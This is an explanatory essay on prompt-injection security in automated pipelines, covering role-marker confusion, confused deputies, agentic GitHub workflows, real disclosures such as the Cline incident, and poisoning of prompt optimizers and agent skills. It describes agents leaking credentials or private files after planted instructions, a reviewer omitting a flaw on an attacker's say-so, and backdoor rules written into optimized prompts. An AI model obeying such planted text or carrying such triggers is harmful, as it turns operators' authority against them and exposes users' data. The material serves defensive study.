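# Security of automated prompts and chained model calls

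## From single prompts to automated pipelines

A large language model is a program that takes in a prompt, which may hold instructions, a question, documents or all of these, and produces text that continues it. In the simplest use, a person types the prompt and reads the answer. In many applications, software now assembles the prompt, and the model's answer goes to another model or to code that acts on it. A pipeline is a system in which several model calls, tools and ordinary code pass results to one another.

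Pipelines often handle untrusted input, such as emails, web pages and customer complaints. Untrusted input is any text that someone other than the system's operator or authorised user could have written or altered. This text can change what the pipeline does. For example, an email that an assistant should only summarise may instead cause it to forward the user's files. An attack in which text supplied as data causes a model to depart from its assigned task is usually called prompt injection. The damage depends on what the pipeline can do and where the untrusted text goes after the first model processes it.

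### One sequence of text

Programmers represent a chat as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's standing directions, "user" for the person's requests, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Systems with tools add a role for whatever the tools return. *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide for programmers, explains that software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) before the model receives it, often adding special markers to show whose turn it is. The choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong set. If the software leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

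A role label is text, like the rest of the prompt. It works because the model was trained to respond to it, and nothing outside the model enforces it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the labels back to a formatting trick. People wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of adding another. Developers later turned these labels into formal markers and then used them for security, with the system's text taking priority over the user's, and the user's over a tool's.

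Ye and colleagues found that the models they tested identified the role of a piece of text far more by its style than by its role marker. They placed identical web text inside each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which marker enclosed a given token. They then ran the classifier on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent on the scale for "reasoning" with their original markers, 83 per cent with every marker removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation inside user markers. Across four models, text in the style of a user's request kept a "user" score of 76 to 88 per cent even inside a tool marker. The four models are older than today's leading systems, and the method assumes that role information has a fairly simple geometric form inside the model.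 But the scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent (a model that can choose and use tools) to leak a file, the attack success rate, or the share of attempts that succeeded, rose from 2 per cent where the planted command scored least like a user's to 70 per cent where it scored most like one.

Developers also mark off data with separators, such as quotation marks, tags, or a sentence saying that what follows is only a document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these devices useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, writing that a malicious instruction in a document carries the same authority as a system command. That overstates how models behave, because they often ignore planted commands. When Ye and colleagues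 hid a plain command in a web page, it succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. When they added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced the models in that test. A security boundary has to hold against whatever wording the attacker picks, so the models' tendency to ignore plain commands did not provide one.

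### Three kinds of automation

The oldest way to automate a prompt is to use a template, a fixed text with gaps that software fills with data each time it calls a model. Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns*, a guide for developers, includes a typical template that asks for persuasive marketing copy and has a gap for the caller's input. The operator writes the fixed text once, but who writes the data depends on the application. In some applications, it could be anyone who can send an email.

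Models can also write the prompts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generated candidate instructions and selected among them. Its instructions matched or beat those of human annotators on all 24 tasks in one set and on 17 of 21 in another. A prompt optimizer is a program that goes further, using a model to revise a prompt repeatedly in response to scores or comments. If the comments come from customers' complaints, the customers' wording can influence the instructions themselves, and the revised instructions then govern every later call. This may be worse than a stranger's text filling a gap in a fixed prompt.

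One model's output can also become another model's input. The first model summarises, translates or sorts text from a stranger, and the second model then receives the result from inside the system. A programmer may well trust a summary because the company's own software produced it, even if they would never trust the original email.

### From hand-run chains to agents

Chaining began as a way to get better work out of weak models. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) used the example of turning blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into friendly advice. A single prompt produced an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all the problems. A chain of three prompts did better. The first listed the problems, the second proposed remedies for each, and the third composed the paragraph. In a study with 20 participants, chains produced the better result about 82 per cent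 of the time. Participants could also read and edit each intermediate result before the next step used it. Wu and colleagues wanted this for transparency and control, but human review between steps also had a security benefit.

Later designs removed the person. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, describes chains in which only code checks the intermediate results, if they are checked at all, and routers in which a model sorts each incoming request and sends it down one of several paths. It distinguishes workflows, where code sets the paths in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own process. The two differ in control flow, the sequence of actions a system takes and the rules that select them. In a workflow, the programmer writes those rules, so a misled model can at most choose the wrong branch from those available. An agent's control flow depends on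 the model's output at each step, so text that influences that output can influence the whole task.

Six months later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product that combined all three kinds of automation. A lead agent breaks a question into parts and writes a task description for each of several subagents, which send their findings directly back to it to be assembled. The lead agent is the orchestrator, the component (a model or ordinary code) that decides which agent or tool runs next. The system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also had a model try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. Anthropic monitors the pattern of the agents' decisions but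 not the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy.

Such systems seem to be spreading fast. Trent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration*, cites the data company Databricks, which reported that its customers' multi-agent workflows grew by 327 per cent in four months. This is a vendor's figure for its own customers, and the growth rate is hard to interpret without the starting number.

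### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had just shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an order to write something else, even when the prompt warned about such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He pointed out that it mattered because programmers were already building products by joining their own instructions to other people's text.

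Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever name the visitor types. A visitor can type text that ends the name early and adds a command, which the database will run. A parameterised query, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`, prevents this because the program sends the query and the name separately. The database interprets the query first, then uses the name only as a value to look for, so the name can change which orders come back but can't turn the lookup into a deletion.

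A prompt template has fixed wording and a gap, much like a parameterised query, but no step determines the operation from the instructions alone before the software fills the gap. The model receives the filled template as one sequence, and any token in it can affect any part of the output, including the part that names a tool or approves a payment. Willison hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A version of GPT-3 already had one, but attacks through the data slot still worked because the model did not treat the contents of the two slots separately. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current model designs.

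In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Prompt injection may never become as rare, because a model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish instructions from data.

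Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes ASIDE, which is probably the nearest thing to a parameterised query inside a model. The application specifies which tokens are data, and the model applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent them. An outsider cannot apply this rotation by typing text, so it is much harder to fake than a written label. But the model needs extra training to use the rotation, and its response is learned, whereas a database handles parameters by a rule in its code.

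### Boundaries and deputies

The older security concept of a trust boundary helps describe what goes wrong in a pipeline. A trust boundary is a point where information passes between parts of a system that have different authority or reliability. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program that data should cross only after validation. The weakness is mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message. Read literally, that covers every prompt template filled with untrusted text. Agents mix data from still more sources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as holding the operator's and user's prompts, tool results and any retrieved documents in a single memory, although these deserve different degrees of trust.

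The other idea is the confused deputy, a component that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A company had a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write usage statistics into a protected folder. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change that file. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy proposed replacing file names with permission tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it.

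David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Careful design can prevent the compiler's confusion, but a model can always mistake whose instructions it is following. A sensible designer therefore assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

### A refund pipeline

The running example from here on is a shop that handles complaints with four components in sequence. Intake code collects a ticket from a web form. A model, the summariser, summarises it. A second model, the decider, compares the summary with the order record and the refund policy, then approves or refuses a refund. Payment code carries out the decision. None of this is unusual. Anthropic lists refund requests among the queries a model can route, and refunds among the actions code can carry out.

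| Component | What comes in | Who controls it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake code | The ticket | The customer, entirely | To file the ticket and pass it on |
| Summariser (model) | A template containing the ticket | The operator writes the template, the customer the ticket | To produce a summary |
| Decider (model) | Refund policy, order record, summary | The operator, except for the summary, which the customer can influence | To approve a refund and set the amount |
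| Payment code | The decision and the amount | The decider | To send the shop's money |

The pipeline has three trust boundaries. The first is where the ticket enters. The second, between the summariser and the decider, is easier to miss because both models belong to the shop, but the summary can be no more reliable than the ticket behind it. The third is where the decider's output triggers a refund. The decider is the deputy here because it can grant a refund and the customer cannot, yet the customer's ticket influences its decision through the summary.

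The ticket should influence the decision, so cutting that line altogether would defeat the purpose. A customer who writes that the kettle arrived broken has given a reason for a refund. If the kettle is fine, that is ordinary fraud, and the shop can deal with it as shops always have. With injection, however, the ticket contains words that pass for the operator's, perhaps a supposed change in the refund policy, and the decider applies them. The decider breaks a rule that David C recommends, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

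### Counting the links

The refund pipeline has three directed links, one from each component to the next. If all four components could message one another, there would be twelve, since each could write to three others. A line of *n* components has *n* − 1 links and a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1), so ten components have 9 links in a line and 90 in a full mesh. Anthropic's research system falls between the two. Its subagents exchange messages with the lead agent but not with one another, so a lead with three subagents has six links.

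More links mean more places to check. In the line, a ticket has one route from intake to payment, and a reliable check anywhere along it covers everything. The mesh has five routes, even counting only those that visit no component twice, and one of them skips both models. Still, the number of routes is only a rough measure of risk, because a ticket can influence all three of the other components in either layout.

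The kind of data a link carries also matters. Red Hat describes designs in which a model without privileges handles the dangerous text and may pass on only values of a few approved types. A free-text summary can contain a whole set of false instructions, whereas a link that carries only "approve" or "refuse" limits an attacker to those two words, although one of them may be what the attacker wants. What the receiving component is allowed to do matters at least as much. Twelve links among models that can only draft text may do less harm than the single link into the payment code. A count of links also misses some channels, such as a customer database that one component writes to and another reads a week later.

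## Untrusted text inserted into automatic prompts

In the refund pipeline, untrusted text first enters through the placeholder in the summariser's template. Shops rarely publish how they fill such placeholders, but many software projects keep their automation in public files, so researchers have studied this kind of attack most closely in those projects.

GitHub is a website where programmers store and develop code. Each project has a repository, and if it is public, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, in response to such events. Projects have long used workflows to test and release software, and many now include an agent that sorts issues or reviews pull requests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search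 of GitHub in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent for this work, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's.

### From an issue to an action

A workflow in OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent, chose labels for new issues. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, use a simplified version of it to show how an outsider's text becomes an action:

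1. A stranger opens an issue, and GitHub starts the workflow.
2. GitHub sets up a runner, a temporary machine, and gives it the keys and permissions that the workflow's author chose.
3. Software fills the template. One line reads `Issue title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}`, and GitHub replaces the expression with whatever the stranger typed.
4. The agent receives the completed prompt and returns a list of labels.
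5. Ordinary code takes that list and runs a command that applies the labels to the issue.

The stranger has no permission to label issues, but the workflow does, so the workflow can become a confused deputy in two places. At step 4, the stranger's text may steer how the agent uses its tools. At step 5, the text may affect what the code does, because the code trusts the agent's answer. A wrong label does little harm, but other workflows with the same structure let the agent run commands or edit code.

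Wang and colleagues built a program that traces outsiders' text through workflow files, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. The program reported 519 flaws, and the team confirmed that 496 were exploitable, so fewer than 4 per cent of the workflows had a confirmed flaw. The program checks whether outsiders' text can reach the agent or a later command, but not whether a particular model would follow instructions in that text.

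### Without a human reader

Before this automation, a maintainer (someone who runs the project) read each issue and decided what to do about it. If an issue title asked them to install an unfamiliar package, they would probably have wondered why. With an automatic trigger, nobody reviews the issue before the agent runs, and an outsider can choose when it runs by opening an issue on GitHub. Guan (2026), in *Comment and Control*, contrasts this with the older kind of attack, in which someone plants text in a web page and waits for a victim to ask an assistant about it.

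A human reader is only a partial safeguard because GitHub hides some text that a model receives, such as HTML comments, which are notes in an issue's source. Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts hidden this way in public repositories. Isbarov and colleagues point out that requiring a maintainer to approve each run blocks an attack only if the maintainer refuses, since approving the run restores the whole risk. The project also loses the automatic service it wanted.

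By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the repository, though a project can turn this rule off. The default helps, but such rules are rare elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found explicit controls over who may start the tool in only 21 of 1,033 reusable AI components.

### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's model, responded to new GitHub issues. The prompt template included the issue's title. The developers had turned off the default rule restricting who could start the agent, so anyone with a GitHub account could do so. They also gave the agent tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

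They had also limited the workflow's GitHub access to reading the code and writing to issues, so it could not change the code. But giving it a shell removed much of the protection those limits provided. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

From there, an attacker could reach Cline's users through a build cache, which stores downloaded software packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. The triage workflow could write to the same cache that the nightly release workflow read from, so an attacker who could run commands during triage could replace the genuine packages with altered ones. The release workflow would then load the altered packages and run the attacker's code where it could access Cline's publishing credentials. These credentials were meant for test versions, but they could also publish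 the main product. A count of links would not include this channel, because the triage agent never sent the release workflow a message.

According to *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, then made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Two days later it told Khan that it had replaced them all.

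Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the online registry that distributes its command-line tool. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

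The evidence for each step of the attack differs:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run an outsider's code | Khan reproduced this in a copy of the repository, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. |
| Altered packages reach the release workflow | Khan did not try this on Cline. In its real nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, he found failures that matched the traces of a cache-attack tool he had published. He could not tell how the intruder had got in. |
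| The intruder obtains publishing credentials | On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for npm and another store. |
| Someone publishes an unauthorised version | Cline confirmed this and compared the files with the previous version. |

Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that started the real attack. Khan presumes that whoever published the release exploited the same flaw. Traces in the nightly runs make that plausible, but a token stolen in some other way would also explain the release. In either case, removing the triage workflow eight days earlier did not prevent the release, but revoking the right token would have.

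### Other vendors' agents

On 4 December 2025, before Cline's developers introduced the problem, the security company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which describes the same pattern in workflows built on Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents and on a GitHub tool for calling models. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected.

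Daelman's main example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The agent there could run only four commands, but one of them could edit issues. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, a planted instruction got the agent to write its secret keys into the text of an issue. In the real repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

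Guan's disclosures followed in April 2026, some made with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Anthropic's security reviewer inserted the title of a pull request into its prompt, and a malicious title made it post credentials as a "security finding". Google's agent posted its own key in public. GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub filtered secrets out of the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned its changes for known types of key, and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three defenses. Another process on the same machine still held the secrets, encoding them hid them from the scanner, and the agent sent them out through GitHub, which the network rules had to allow. The attack required a person to assign an issue to Copilot, but the malicious instructions were in an HTML comment that the person would not see.

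All three companies paid Guan a reward. Anthropic blocked the command he had used to list the credentials, though he noted that other commands could reach the same data. Anthropic also told him that the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the companies published an advisory, so projects that had copied the vulnerable set-up might not have known to change it.

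### Later cases

Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, the Anthropic product that Cline had used. Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without the workflow's secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach them. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May.

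In July, Levi's *GitLost* demonstrated a leak through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that lets teams describe automation in ordinary language. The agent could read public and private repositories in the same organisation. Levi opened a public issue that posed as a request from a sales executive, and the agent posted the contents of a private file in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got around them by trying different wordings.

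A month later, at the Black Hat security conference, the company Novee presented flaws in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the flaws were in the vendors' own repositories, running default configurations, which makes it hard to blame the whole pattern on careless customers. SC Media adds that Novee found another way to get data out of Claude Code, by encoding it in requests to a repository on another site.

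These are all researchers' demonstrations. There is less evidence of real attacks, but Microsoft describes one in which an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature led an agent to propose a change to a documentation site. The change contained hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if the project had accepted it. The target was a copy of a major project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

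### Model failures and configuration failures

In the Cline case, the model wrongly followed an instruction in an issue title. People made the other mistakes by letting anyone start the agent, giving it a shell, sharing a cache with the release workflow and deleting the wrong token. Other failures come from flaws in the vendor's software. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude Code Action did not check whether the account that triggered it belonged to a human user, which let attackers start workflows with untrusted text.

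Isbarov and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure by experiment. They ran the vendors' real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories and attacked them through the text of issues and pull requests, and through instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which projects use to give agents standing guidance. Anyone can include such a file in a pull request. The workflow copied the file onto the runner with the other proposed changes. The agent's software then loaded it as the operator's guidance before the review began, so an outsider could write instructions for the agent that would review their code.

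| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull-request text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
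| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, followed planted instructions both in the issue or pull-request text and in files, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them in both places. Four other models resisted every attack in the issue or pull-request text but followed every attack in a file. In one comparison, an instruction to reveal a key failed in all five runs on each Gemini model when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five when it was in the file.

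Issue text may still matter for recent models. A score of zero in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. Khan's issue title worked on Claude Opus 4.5 every time, perhaps because it presented the command as a routine step after a tool error. Neither test covers the newer models that the vendors have since released.

GitHub's standard component for copying a repository onto the runner leaves an access token in a file there. Adding a one-line setting that prevents this reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to six, and all five legitimate review tasks still worked. Isbarov and colleagues also tried three existing test suites that simulate an agent's tools. Of 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, the best suite missed ten and the other two missed all of them, mainly because the simulations had no token file to steal from.

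However, limiting the agent's tools cannot prevent every attack. In one test, a pull request added a subtly flawed security module and an instruction file that said a separate team reviewed such code. Claude did not report the flaw, although it had caught it when the file was absent. The attacker needed no credentials or commands because the attack only required the reviewer to omit something.

### What escaping and cleaning can do

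Escaping means altering or wrapping text so that a program treats it only as data. It works well against ordinary script injection, where a workflow pastes an outsider's text into a shell command. On 1 September 2026, someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden shell commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the commands could run only where a workflow inserted such text directly into shell code. The security company Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases. The attack did not require manipulating a model. The usual fix is to pass the text in an environment variable, a named value that the shell can use without interpreting it as code.

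Google's workflow in the PromptPwnd case stored the issue's title and body in environment variables, which kept the shell from running them as commands. The workflow then put the same text in the prompt, and the model still followed the instructions in it. A program can make text safe for a shell by neutralising the characters that matter in shell syntax, but this doesn't work for a model because it can respond to a request in any wording, so there is no fixed set of characters to neutralise.

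Cleaning the text can still remove particular tricks. Software can escape quotation marks so that an issue title doesn't break the format around it, or delete HTML comments so that a maintainer and the model see the same text. Deleting HTML comments would have removed the hidden instructions in Guan's attack on Copilot, but not the instructions in Levi's, which anyone could read in the issue. Leaving the issue out of the template doesn't prevent an attack if the agent later fetches the issue with its own tools. Daelman found that fetching it this way was almost always enough to leak a privileged token when outsiders could start Claude's workflow. Wang and colleagues don't count a warning in the prompt as a safeguard in their analysis, because the warning is part of the same text that the attacker is trying to influence.

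Cleaning is more dependable when the data can take only a few forms. In the labelling workflow, code could discard any answer that is not on the project's list of labels, so the most an attacker could get out of the final step is a wrong label. The refund shop could accept only digits as an order number, but it can't restrict the complaint in this way because the customer has to be free to describe what went wrong with the kettle.

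## Prompts written and revised by models

So far, the shop's staff have written the fixed part of each template, and customers could change only the text in the gap. If the shop uses a prompt optimizer, customers may influence the fixed part as well.

### The loop

A prompt optimizer repeats a short cycle:

1. Software runs the current prompt on a batch of examples, such as last week's tickets.
2. A scorer rates each answer. The scorer may be a test with known answers, another model or the customers themselves.
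3. A model receives the prompt, the answers and the scores, often with written comments, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The software adopts the revision, in some designs only if it scores better, and starts again.

*DSPy* (2023) introduced a programming system that replaces long handwritten templates with short declarations of what each model call takes in and returns. A compiler searches for prompts that improve a measure the programmer has chosen. *TextGrad* (2024) introduced a way to pass written criticism backwards through a pipeline. A model comments on the final output, then on each earlier text that contributed to it, using the comments so far, until the criticism reaches the prompt.

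*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single one. At each step, the program picks a prompt that does best on at least one validation example (an example set aside for choosing between prompts) and runs it on a small batch of examples. The program then gives a model the prompt, a record of the run, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and the model writes a new version. If the new version beats the old one on the same batch, it joins the pool. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation examples. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6 per cent on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

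Newer optimizers revise skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of edits at each step and accepts the result only if it raises a validation score. With GPT-5.5, it raised accuracy on a spreadsheet benchmark from 41.8 to 80.7 per cent, while GEPA reached 73.6 per cent and TextGrad made no improvement. The validation score measures how well the agent does the task and does not directly measure safety.

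### How data becomes a standing instruction

GEPA turned a one-line prompt asking for a search query into a long guide with lessons, strategies and examples. The guide included a suggested query about the population of Madeira in 2011, a detail that presumably came from a training question. This detail was harmless, but a customer's words could enter a prompt in the same way.

Suppose the shop optimizes the decider's prompt every night on that day's tickets, using customers' ratings as the score. Customers who get refunds probably give better ratings, so the prompt may gradually come to favor refunds even without an attack. A dishonest customer could also write in several tickets that skipping the order check led to a quick, satisfactory refund. If the optimizer then adds an instruction to skip the check, deleting the tickets would not remove it from the prompt. Unlike an ordinary injection,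 this instruction would affect later tickets without having to be repeated in each one.

An attacker who controls the queries can choose some of the examples the prompt runs on, while one who controls the scores can decide which answers the optimizer treats as good. The shop's customers would have some control over both, because they write the tickets and rate the outcomes.

### Zhao and colleagues' experiment

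Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested these two kinds of control separately. They used TextGrad to optimize a system prompt that initially told the model only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, both answered the queries and revised the prompt. They used 100 queries for training and 300 for testing, all from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Each run had 50 steps of ten queries each. The optimizer's stated goal was helpfulness, and by default it received helpfulness scores from a separate model trained to rate answers.

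Here the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests that drew a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues measured it for the starting prompt and after every step, then calculated the change as

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, ASR₂, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

where ASR₀ is the starting rate. They took the maximum because a developer might stop at any step and there is no standard number of steps. This makes the figure a worst case. Adding steps can raise it but never lower it, and it also picks up chance variation. If all 50 prompts were equally safe, but their measured rates varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the highest would on average be about 3.4 points above the true rate. A developer who used the last prompt, or the one with the best helpfulness score, might see a much smaller change.

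| What the optimizer received | Starting rate | Highest rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful queries, scores from a different helpfulness model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmfulness scores in place of helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Fake scores inside the queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
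| Fake scores, correctness as the real score | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Fake scores, only 10 per cent of the data poisoned | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fake scores, with the boundaries of each query marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the other two columns because of rounding.)

Harmful queries alone did not work. The change is calculated from a maximum, so −0.02 means all 50 revised prompts were safer than the starting one. After the first batch, the optimizer added instructions to refuse harmful requests, although its goal was only to increase helpfulness.

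Controlling the scores had a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness scores with harmfulness scores while still telling the optimizer to maximise helpfulness. The highest attack success rate was 54 per cent, with a prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Another optimizer, Trace, revises prompts differently but gave a similar change of 0.45.

In the fake-score attack, an outsider with no access to the scorer adds an invented rating to the text of each query, high for requests that are likely to draw a harmful answer and low for the rest. The optimizer receives this rating along with the real one and may treat both as feedback. This is prompt injection against the model that revises the prompt. The change of 0.23 is less certain than the result for direct control of the scores. The attack success rate rose in only 44 per cent of steps, compared with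 49 per cent in the run with no fake scores, so the 0.23 figure may depend heavily on a few bad prompts.

The test with 10 per cent poisoned data is more realistic, since most of a company's customers are not attackers. The other 90 per cent of the queries came from a mostly harmless collection. But Zhao and colleagues don't report a run with the same mixture but without the fake scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.10 came from the attack.

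### Why the choice of score mattered

With correctness scores, harmful queries raised the attack success rate by 0.18 even though nobody had tampered with the scores, not much less than the fake scores did. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the original helpfulness score also reflected harmlessness, so the optimizer could improve its score by making the prompt safer. A score that measures only whether an answer is correct and complete rewards refusals less, and the optimizer may remove caution from the prompt because it lowers the score.

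A poor choice of score also made the fake-score attack stronger. With correctness scores, the attack's highest rate was 56 per cent, slightly above the 54 per cent from direct control of the scores. A company that chooses a reasonable-sounding measure could therefore give an outsider nearly as much influence as someone who had broken into its scoring service.

The same optimizer can make a system safer if its prompts are scored on safety. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used GEPA to write extra prompt text that would stop an assistant from saving an attacker's text in its memory. The feedback covered both successful attacks and legitimate requests that the assistant had wrongly blocked. On GPT-5.4, the resulting text reduced the rate of malicious saves to 1 per cent, and the assistant still made all the legitimate saves.

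### Poisoned answers in a newer optimizer

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4.1, and the closest recent test used one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, by tampering with the reference answers that SkillOpt treats as correct. They put a code word in 30 per cent of 400 training questions and gave a fixed phrase as the correct answer to each of those. In all three runs, the optimizer wrote a rule linking the code word to the phrase. The agent then gave the phrase on all 200 new questions with the code word and on none of the 200 without it.

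Only one run had a matching clean run. The model answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned skill and 171 with the clean one. A developer checking accuracy on such questions would have had little reason to suspect the skill.

SkillOpt's validation step should reject edits that don't help, but it judges each set of edits as a whole, so a malicious edit can pass alongside a useful one. Koh and colleagues tested this with a version of the malicious rule that did not affect ordinary answers. Alone, this rule left the average validation score at 0.170. A useful edit raised the score to 0.373, and the two together scored 0.378 and passed every time.

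An attacker can gain a further advantage by also poisoning the validation answers. In four smaller runs, the optimizer wrote the malicious rule every time. It did not adopt the rule when all the validation answers were clean, but it did when 5, 10 or 20 per cent were poisoned. There was only one run at each level, so the results don't show how many poisoned answers an attacker needs.

The attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where the agent had to write the phrase in a particular cell as well as do the real work. No exact rule survived in any of the three runs. The optimizer had instructions to avoid details specific to one task, so it left out the exact phrase. When Koh and colleagues relaxed that instruction, the limit on edits still removed the rule in two of the three runs. These features made the attack harder, but they were meant to produce better skills, and an attacker might find a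 way around them.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents write skills from records of earlier tasks, without a list of correct answers. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an outsider contributes some of these records. Each planted record described an ordinary task but made a harmful step, such as sending data to an outside address, look necessary for success. When three of the 30 records were planted, the harmful step entered the new skill in 546 of 600 trials on the SkillClaw system and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill.

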